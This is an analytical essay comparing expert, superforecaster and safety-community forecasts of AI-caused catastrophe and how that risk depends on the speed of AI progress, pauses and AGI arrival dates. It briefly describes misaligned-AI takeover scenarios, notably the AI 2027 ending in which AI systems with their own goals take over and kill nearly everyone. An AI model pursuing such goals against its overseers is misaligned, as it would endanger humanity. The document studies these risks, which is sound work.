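Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then. They disagreed about how quickly such systems would then change the world. The concerned group's median answer for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the sceptics answered "never".

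The concerned group and the sceptics were just as far apart on the economy. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%.

The sceptics expected a long gap between clever AI and dominant AI for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, where the last few difficulties took years to overcome. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and businesses usually take a long time to adopt new technology. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the concerned group 4%.

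Most of the sceptics expected AI to transform the world slowly, so their estimate of 0.12% doesn't mean they thought AI would be safe if it did so rapidly. One said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The disagreement shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI. Besides extinction, these included the population falling below half its 2023 level and typical well-being falling below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale.

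| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a thousand-year risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because the researchers took the median of each row separately.)

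The concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Including the milder outcomes reduced the gap to less than five times, and also extending the deadline to a thousand years made the two estimates nearly equal. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would destroy humanity or only do terrible damage, and about when. The concerned group placed nearly all the risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of it later.

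The sceptics expected AI to take centuries to become dominant, and still gave it a 30% chance of causing a disaster on this scale. This counts against the idea that slow progress is enough to make AI safe. But the sceptics weren't asked how much higher the risk would be if the change took only 20 years, so they may still have thought that a slow transition was much safer than a fast one.

### Pauses, regulation and falling investment

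The participants also estimated how the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if particular events happened by 2030. Several of these events concerned the pace of AI or efforts to control it.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned group's risk (if it happens; if not) | Sceptics' risk (if it happens; if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international agreements pause AI capabilities research for at least six months | 5%; 3% | 9%; 21.8% | 0.09%; 0.10% |
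| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12%; 5% | 10%; 25.8% | 0.05%; 0.11% |
| The US government adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies | 36%; 50% | 18%; 27.8% | 0.10%; 0.14% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80%; 10% | 21%; 21% | 0.10%; 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.1% | 0.30%; 0.10% |

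The concerned group associated slower progress with much lower risk and a sudden acceleration with higher risk. Its estimate of the risk was less than half as large with a pause or a collapse in investment as without one. Compulsory testing, which would not necessarily slow progress, did not change the median estimate in either group.

The sceptics' estimates started very low but moved in the same directions. The collapse in investment halved their estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful only after 2100, so a slowdown made them more confident that nothing dangerous would exist before then. For these sceptics, at least part of the apparent benefit of slower progress comes from the choice of 2100 as the cut-off.

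As with other conditional forecasts, these differences don't measure the effect of the event alone. The researchers judged from the written explanations that most participants had considered everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. For example, six months of extra safety research would hardly cut the risk by more than half, but an enforced pause would also show that rival governments could cooperate.

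A collapse in investment might instead mean that the technology had disappointed. It would involve no cooperation, yet the concerned group associated it with a similar fall in risk. This is modest evidence that they thought slower progress was safer in itself, since cooperation can't explain both results. But if the technology disappointed, dangerous AI might also not arrive by 2100, so it is again hard to tell whether the group thought a catastrophe would be prevented or only delayed.

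When asked to assume a year of transformative economic growth by 2070, ten of the 22 participants raised their estimate of the risk, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, particularly because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Forecasts that assume rapid progress may therefore also reflect reassuring information about safety that is unrelated to speed.

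The individual numbers are also fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, and the researchers used their other answers to calculate the risk if an event did not happen. In a ten-minute forecast, the sceptics gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of the twelve policies. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, they gave a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five, which ought to be less likely. Each group had only 11 people, so a median could also shift noticeably if one or two of them changed their minds.

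The researchers also calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much participants could expect to learn from the answer. It combines the size of the change in someone's risk estimate with the probability of the event that would cause it. The maximum is what they would learn from knowing whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. For the median concerned participant, the pause question scored 0.27% of that maximum and the investment question 0.67%. For the median sceptic, both scored almost zero. The concerned group's score for the pause question is low mainly because they thought a pause was very unlikely.

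In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure to find questions that would help people judge the risk of extinction from AI. They developed questions from interviews with 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and compared some of them with popular questions from forecasting websites. Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities. A website question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13% of the maximum. Of the top-scoring questions, it was the closest to a deliberate slowdown. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, scored 1.68%; this revenue is a rough sign of how quickly AI is spreading. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people failing to respond effectively.

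As with the pause, computing restrictions could have received a score this low even if these forecasters thought restrictions would greatly reduce the risk. The forecasters may have considered restrictions too unlikely to be worth watching for, or so likely that their adoption would be no surprise.

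## The 2026 expert panel on slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how risky AI would be if progress were slower. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The forecasts come from the ninth survey, or "wave", of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same people about AI roughly monthly since June 2025. The 2022 tournament had fewer experts and did not ask about slower progress.

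### Who sits on the panel

The institute looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute.

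Not everyone answers every wave. The second, in August and September 2025, drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The eighth ended in May 2026, eight days before the ninth began. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth waves. Only about 60 of them can have been superforecasters, so at least 200 experts were still active at that point.

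The researchers listed about 4,000 suitable experts, and fewer than one in ten joined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. The researchers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophes. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both gaps, which barely changed the results.

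That check provides less reassurance about forecasts of catastrophe, because the first three waves were about what AI will be able to do, how much electricity it will use and how many people will adopt it. People drawn to effective altruism probably differ from other experts much more on the chance of a catastrophe than on any of those subjects, so the weighting may matter more in the ninth wave.

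A member's profession seems to matter less. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, compares how computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers answered questions about the pace of AI. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is close to what chance would produce.

### The three scenarios for 2030

Panellists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. The table gives some of the main details from Murphy and colleagues' account of the first wave. The institute's short description of the slow and rapid scenarios in the ninth wave matches these details.

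| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months and creates revolutionary technologies |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
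| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

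In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional would for the same amount of working time. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so progress would still count as rapid if governments had banned most uses of a superhuman system.

Panellists in the first wave considered which scenario would best match reality, so each scenario covers a range of futures. A complete halt in AI progress in 2026 would be closest to the slow scenario, and superintelligence in 2029 would be closest to the rapid one.

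The descriptions also leave out why progress was slow or rapid, so panellists had to imagine a cause. The difference between their forecasts may therefore not be the causal effect of slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that it can "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

### The risk of catastrophe at each speed

In the ninth wave, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 800 million deaths at today's population.

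| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

These are the experts' medians. The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the estimated risk is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress, but both estimates are so small that the ratio means little.

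Slower progress might only postpone a catastrophe, as many of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration seem to have assumed. The 2026 forecasts allow a rough test of this. If slow progress only delayed the same dangers, the risk in the slow world would follow the same path as in the rapid world, some years later. In the rapid world the risk rises from 1% in 2030 to 5% in 2050, so it would pass 2% in about 2035 if it rose steadily. In the slow world it reaches 2% only in 2100, so the delay would have to be about 65 years.

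Few people would expect slow progress before 2030 to delay powerful AI by that much, but some of the experts may have expected a very long delay, because slow progress would be a sign that AGI is hard to build. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. In the rapid scenario, something like AGI arrives about 20 years earlier. In the slow scenario, it probably arrives well after 2050, and it is more likely that nobody builds it this century. Part of the gap between 2% and 10% must come from futures in which dangerous AI has not arrived by 2100. The rest would be risk that slower progress removes rather than postpones, but the figures don't show how large each part is.

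Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including war and disease. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100. The institute then calculated what share of this risk each expert had attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Judging by these shares, the experts seem to have thought that other catastrophes were about as likely under slow progress as under rapid progress. If AI accounts for 10 points out of 15 under rapid progress, everything else accounts for about 5. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total under slow progress, the total is nearly 7%, and everything else again accounts for about 5. That would be surprising if many of the experts had pictured a great war slowing AI down. The evidence is weak, because it combines medians from different questions and because rapid progress might both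 cure diseases and destabilise governments, with the two effects cancelling out. It also doesn't rule out causes of slow progress that affect only the danger from AI, such as an unusually careful AI industry.

It is not entirely clear which catastrophes count as AI-related. Some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought that the main dangers apart from AI would remain separate from it. Two experts who expect the same pandemic in 2070, designed by terrorists with a chatbot's help, could therefore disagree about whether it is AI-related. This could exaggerate the effect of faster progress, because more disasters will involve AI in some way when highly capable AI is widespread. The total risk from any cause avoids this problem, and it also rises sharply with faster progress, from nearly 7% on the calculation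 above to 15%.

The speed of AI progress made less difference to forecasts of more ordinary harm, such as cybercrime. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 50% more. Speed had a larger effect on political forecasts. Without assuming a particular speed, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian.

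### How much the experts and other groups disagreed

The experts behind these medians disagreed a lot. For questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. When they asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. There is no reason to expect more agreement about catastrophes in 2100.

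A fivefold difference between two medians also doesn't mean that a typical expert expects a fivefold increase. Suppose three experts give 1%, 2% and 9% for slow progress and, in the same order, 10%, 2% and 12% for rapid progress. The median rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the first expert's estimate rises tenfold, the second's stays the same and the third's rises by a third.

All three groups on the panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Despite their similar forecasts here, experts and superforecasters may well still differ about catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

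The 2026 panel was less worried than the AI experts in the tournament, who gave a median of 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress. The panel's figure was lower than that even for rapid progress. But more than half of the 2026 panel are economists and policy researchers, so the difference may come from who was answering, and it is not good evidence that experts have become less worried.

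### Less time to adapt, and the value of a warning

Panellists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would bring protective rules in time. Their forecasts for the smaller disaster help to judge this. Experts most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. They gave a 62% chance that such a disaster happens by 2050. If it does, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035, which implies overall chances of about 16% and 31%.

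In the slow scenario, a warning in the early 2030s would leave time to act before AI could match the best human experts. In the rapid scenario, AI would reach that level by the end of 2030, probably before any disaster on this scale had occurred to prompt new rules. These forecasts did not assume any particular speed of progress, and rapid progress might also bring the first disaster forward. Still, they suggest that people who expect a warning to come in time are partly assuming slow progress.

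The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

### The dispute over the scenarios

Soon after the institute published its first results in November 2025, critics complained that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress. In it, household robots load dishwashers and AI handles half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. None of the scenarios described a world in which AI hardly improved. Calling this one "slow" and placing it at the bottom of the scale could lead people to treat it as the least progress that would happen.

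One of the researchers replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected even less progress could still choose the slow scenario. He added that people disagree about what AI can already do, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. It is hard to know whether the wording biased the answers, because the institute would have had to try a second version.

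The other criticism was that the institute had reported forecasts of a vote as if they were probabilities. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The answer can differ from the probability of the scenario. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the vote is then 26%. If she gives the single most likely result instead, she will answer 10%. If she misreads the question, she will probably answer 20%.

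The researchers asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote because no objective test will settle which scenario came true. They can count the votes in 2030 and reward the panellists who predicted them best. But they accepted that they had misdescribed the answers, and on 25 November 2025 they corrected *Introducing LEAP*. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

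The mistake about probabilities does not affect the catastrophe forecasts. In the ninth wave, panellists assumed a scenario and then gave the risk, so their answers don't depend on how likely the scenario is. The mistake would matter only to someone who used the old shares to combine the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall estimate of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. If rapid progress had a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, the moderate scenario would need a risk of about 1.2% to produce that total. If rapid progress had only a 15% chance, the figure would be 1.7%. Both are much closer to the 1% for slow progress than to the 5% for rapid progress, which suggests that most of the increase in risk comes between moderate and rapid progress. But the calculation combines medians from separate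 questions with guesses about the weights, so it is only weak evidence.

The complaint about the slow scenario matters because, if that scenario already includes very capable AI, 2% is not the risk in a world where AI stops improving, which might be lower. By the ninth wave, though, the scenario had become much less demanding, at least for software. In early May 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that one of Anthropic's models could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The best result in April had been an hour and a half. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

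Panellists imagining slow progress in June 2026 therefore had to suppose that AI would improve very little in the next four and a half years. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at almost everything by the end of 2030. The gap between 2% and 10% thus reflects the difference between a near standstill and one of the fastest courses anyone predicts. A policy that delayed powerful AI by two or three years would move progress only part of the way from the rapid scenario to the slow one.

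### What rapid progress might bring

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results, which are again conditional on slow or rapid progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for life expectancy in the United States in 2100 was 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, compared with 79 today.

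Experts also expected rapid progress to make people richer. Their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. They expected less change in developing countries, where growth would be close to 6%. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of the usual way out of poverty.

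Together, the two waves show roughly why someone might both fear rapid progress and want it. Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe kills 800 million people, the minimum under the definition, the added risk amounts to an average of 64 million extra deaths. Rapid progress would also prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050. If the difference stayed that large until 2100, it would save nearly 58 million people, not counting those saved from cancer, heart disease or other conditions that AI might help treat.

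The comparison is crude, and it favours faster progress much less if a catastrophe might kill half of humanity or all of it. Someone who cares about future generations would also give extinction far more weight than the deaths of everyone alive today. The benefits of faster progress are also uncertain. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would do much for the three diseases in the near term, because the deaths occur mainly in poor places with weak health systems.

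The panel also did not expect rapid progress to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Some panellists wrote that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI could leave people without a sense of purpose. Someone who judges progress by life satisfaction would find little reason in these forecasts to accept a higher risk. Even so, in the eighth wave, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

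## Safety specialists who estimate risk by arrival date or by cause

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and a 45% chance if it arrives after 2060. He gave these estimates in *Forecasting thread* (2022), a discussion on two web forums popular with people who work on AI risk. Lifland knew of no earlier survey on how the risk depends on when AGI arrives, and he invited readers to add their own estimates.

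The question had no end date, so the difference between 60% and 45% can't come from excluding catastrophes after a deadline. But it did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

### Lifland's figures

| AGI arrives | Chance of this date | Risk of existential catastrophe | Contribution to total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 |
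| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, close to Lifland's starting estimate of about 50% overall. This shows that his numbers are consistent, but it is not independent evidence for them. Lifland called the answer exploratory and said he had "very roughly" translated intuitions into forecasts, which probably explains why the risk falls by exactly five points at every step. The chances in the second column add up to 100%, so the probability that AGI never arrives is treated as zero.

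Lifland's intuitions concerned how humanity might succeed, and he put the chance of failure at 50%. He thought there was a 10% chance that alignment would turn out not to be very hard, so that common-sense precautions would be enough. He gave another 20% to people solving it mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. In a further 20%, the technical work would succeed only with very strong help from governance, which would slow AI development and give researchers a long time with systems advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet able to cause an existential catastrophe.

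Lifland concluded that AGI's arrival date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". If alignment is easy, an early arrival does little harm. He thought the date mattered most if success depends mainly on technical work. In that case a later date probably helps, because more people can enter the field and do more research, though he worried that it might leave less time to study powerful systems.

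Lifland was least sure about the futures that need strong governance. Extra years might produce more warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that alarm people into acting. But the delay might also put the technology in the hands of leaders who care less about alignment and are harder to negotiate with. He guessed that a later arrival would help slightly on balance.

Slowing down is essential to a fifth of Lifland's futures, but the arrival date makes little difference to them because the slowdown happens once AI is already advanced. AGI that arrived in 2035 after five careful years might be safer than AGI that arrived in 2060 after a frantic final year. Lifland's estimates by date therefore don't measure how much he thought a slower final stretch would help.

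### Other answers in the thread

About 40 people answered each question in the thread's poll, and most thought the date mattered more than Lifland did. The table gives the approximate median, leaving out a duplicate set of answers that Kokotajlo entered by mistake. It also gives the individual answers of Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

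| AGI arrives | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Grace | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 95% | 73% | no answer | 87% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 90% | 53% | 12% | 74% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 75% | 41% | 11% | 65% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 30% | 8% | 45% |
| After 2060 | 50% | 28% | 4% | 34% |

The median estimate is 40 percentage points lower if AGI arrives after 2060 than if it arrives in the late 2020s, compared with 15 points lower for Lifland. Grace's estimate falls by only eight points, but that is two-thirds of the risk she saw for the late 2020s. Oliver Habryka, who runs one of the two forums, was at the other extreme, with 92% for the late 2020s and 87% for 2040 to 2060. His estimate fell by five points between those periods, close to Grace's drop of four.

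Two respondents thought a later AGI would be more dangerous. One put the risk at 28% if AGI arrived before 2025 and 63% if it arrived after 2060. Neither gave a reason in the thread, but they may have shared Lifland's worry about less cautious leaders. Any forum reader could answer the poll, and the volunteers who did were mostly very worried about AI, so the medians may not be typical even of safety specialists.

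Kokotajlo explained why his risk estimates for late arrival dates were higher than he had expected. He had previously said that if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two well-known researchers with later forecasts, were right about timing, humanity would probably be fine. But AGI could also arrive in 2042 without their being right, in what he called "weird" worlds, such as one where a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a ban that holds for 15 years until North Korea builds AGI. He thought such a world was more dangerous than one where AGI was simply hard to build, because by then AI would be cheaper to make and might improve more abruptly.

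Kokotajlo's 50% for a late AGI has the same problem as other conditional forecasts. It averages over everything that might have made AGI late, which makes delay look less useful than some kinds of delay would be. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out the negotiated slowdown he recommends. The two estimates are four years apart and may not describe exactly the same outcome, but he plausibly regards a late AGI after a well-run slowdown as much safer than a late AGI in general.

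### The Metaculus forecasts

The thread led to a public forecasting question on Metaculus in October 2022, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* In November 2025, forecasters put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives from 2025 to 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% from 2040 to 2059 and 15% from 2060 to 2099. The forecast for arrival before 2025, which didn't happen, was also 50%.

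These forecasters were less worried than the people in Lifland's thread, especially about late arrival dates, but they saw a strong connection between date and risk. Their risk estimate is 22 points lower if AGI arrives in the 2030s instead of the late 2020s, and another 12 points lower if it arrives in the 2040s or 2050s. For 2060 to 2099, it falls by only one more point. If they are right, a ten-year delay would reduce risk a great deal now but hardly at all after the middle of the century.

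Metaculus plans to resolve the question in January 2125. That leaves about 90 years for a catastrophe to follow an AGI built in the 2030s, but as little as 25 for one built in the 2090s. Unlike in Lifland's thread, some of the decline in risk for later AGI dates could therefore reflect the deadline. The deadline probably can't explain the steep early decline, since a catastrophe would have most of a century to follow AGI in either 2028 or 2035.

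The estimates of at least 15% existential risk for every arrival date are also hard to reconcile with other forecasts on the same website. In will_aldred's *five years after agi will humans be extinct* (2024), forecasters gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct within five years of AGI. They also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. Someone could hold all these views if she thought that most existential catastrophes would leave many people alive but powerless, or that extinction would usually come long after AGI. It is at least as likely that the questions attracted different people, and that those who chose to forecast existential risk by date were unusually worried.

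### Lifland's forecasts since 2022

Lifland later worked full time with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing, and AI systems with their own goals take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and the new systems turn out to be aligned, although nobody has had time to make sure.

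In the AXRP interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had also tried to write a good ending for a world where a few months would not be enough, but could not make it seem realistic because it needed too much cooperation between governments. This fits his 2022 answer fairly well. Long slowdowns might prevent catastrophe in some futures, but they require political conditions he found hard to imagine. The team later wrote such a scenario as a recommendation in *AI 2040*.

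He also told AXRP that he thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since keeping them alive would require very little of it. His estimates of existential catastrophe are therefore not estimates of extinction.

His views on timing have changed far more. In 2022 he gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. His median was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described another slight move earlier.

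The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They called for an urgent pause, or at least a much slower pace, arguing that companies were not on track to align such systems.

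In Lifland's 2022 estimates, the arrival date had only a modest effect on risk. If AGI were certain to arrive before 2030 and the risk for that period were still 60%, the overall risk would rise from about 50% to 60%. He may well have changed the 60% since then, because he now knows much more about the systems in question. But even in the 2022 estimates, the ten-point difference in existential risk is large enough to justify a lot of effort to gain time.

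### Bensinger's survey of causes

Asking specialists about the causes of risk is another way to find out what extra time might achieve. More time should help if most of the danger comes from unfinished safety research, but it might not if the danger would remain after any amount of research.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies. Bensinger asked for the probability that the future will be far less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked for the probability that this will happen because AI systems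 did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to that question was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Bensinger defined "enough" research by telling respondents to compare the real future with one where ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers work on safety for 200 years before AGI arrives. Computers would run copies of the researchers' minds at high speed, so nothing else about the world would change. The first question therefore measures how much risk respondents think a huge research effort would remove.

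The ten-point gap between the medians suggests that about a third of the risk from misaligned AI would remain even then. Respondents said this could happen because companies might ignore the research or apply it badly. They also said that alignment might be impossible, or that a safe system might always be less capable than an unsafe one, so competition would favour the unsafe one. One respondent, who gave 20% and 90%, said that technical research was necessary but that humanity also needed a major effort on many other things.

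The gap is only a rough guide, because the first risk can include harms that the second does not. Some respondents gave a higher number for the first question than for the second, because good research might also prevent disasters in which AI does exactly what its owners want. One mentioned coordination failures that could lead to nuclear war. Such answers narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to how easily misalignment can be prevented.

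The 20% assumes an effort equal to two million years of work by one researcher, so it does not measure the share of futures that slower progress would save. If 2,000 people worked on safety, a ten-year delay would provide 20,000 years of work, or 1% of that effort. The early years of work may be the most useful, but the delay would still provide much less research than respondents were asked to imagine. Governments could also pay for more research without slowing AI.

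Bensinger's scenario left out other effects of extra time. Researchers could study more advanced systems, and governments could learn from accidents and write rules. One respondent noted that these are hard to separate, because a civilisation willing to stop and do that much research first would probably be patient enough to remove the vast majority of the risk. Another said that the first answer would change a lot if the ten thousand researchers built the AGI themselves over 200 years instead of handing a plan to somebody else.

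Answers also varied by employer. The median answer to the second question was 70% among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who named another organisation. A similar survey that Sam Clarke helped to run, with only one respondent from MIRI, found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause. This survey should have produced the higher estimate, because its question included deliberate misuse of AI. Bensinger suggested that its answer options had pulled estimates down, because 14 options were below 10% and only two were above 90%.

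Clarke's team also asked respondents to estimate the risk if the communities most concerned with the long-term future did no further work on AI safety or governance. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25%, so respondents apparently thought that a small number of people could prevent a large part of the danger. Many respondents belonged to those communities and had some reason to think well of the work, but their answers again suggest that effort matters separately from the arrival date.

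### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine leaders and researchers agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

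People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 would mean that risk estimates fell in a perfect straight line as expected dates got later. Differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in twenty even if there were no connection.

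A stronger correlation still wouldn't show that these people thought delay would help. Suppose Priya expects AGI in 2029 and puts the risk at 50%, while Tom expects it in 2040 and puts the risk at 15%. If Priya thinks alignment is nearly impossible and Tom thinks it is easy, both may believe the date makes no difference to the risk, yet their answers would still produce a negative correlation. People who believe AI systems are already close to human ability may also find it easier to believe they are dangerous, and that alone could connect the two answers.

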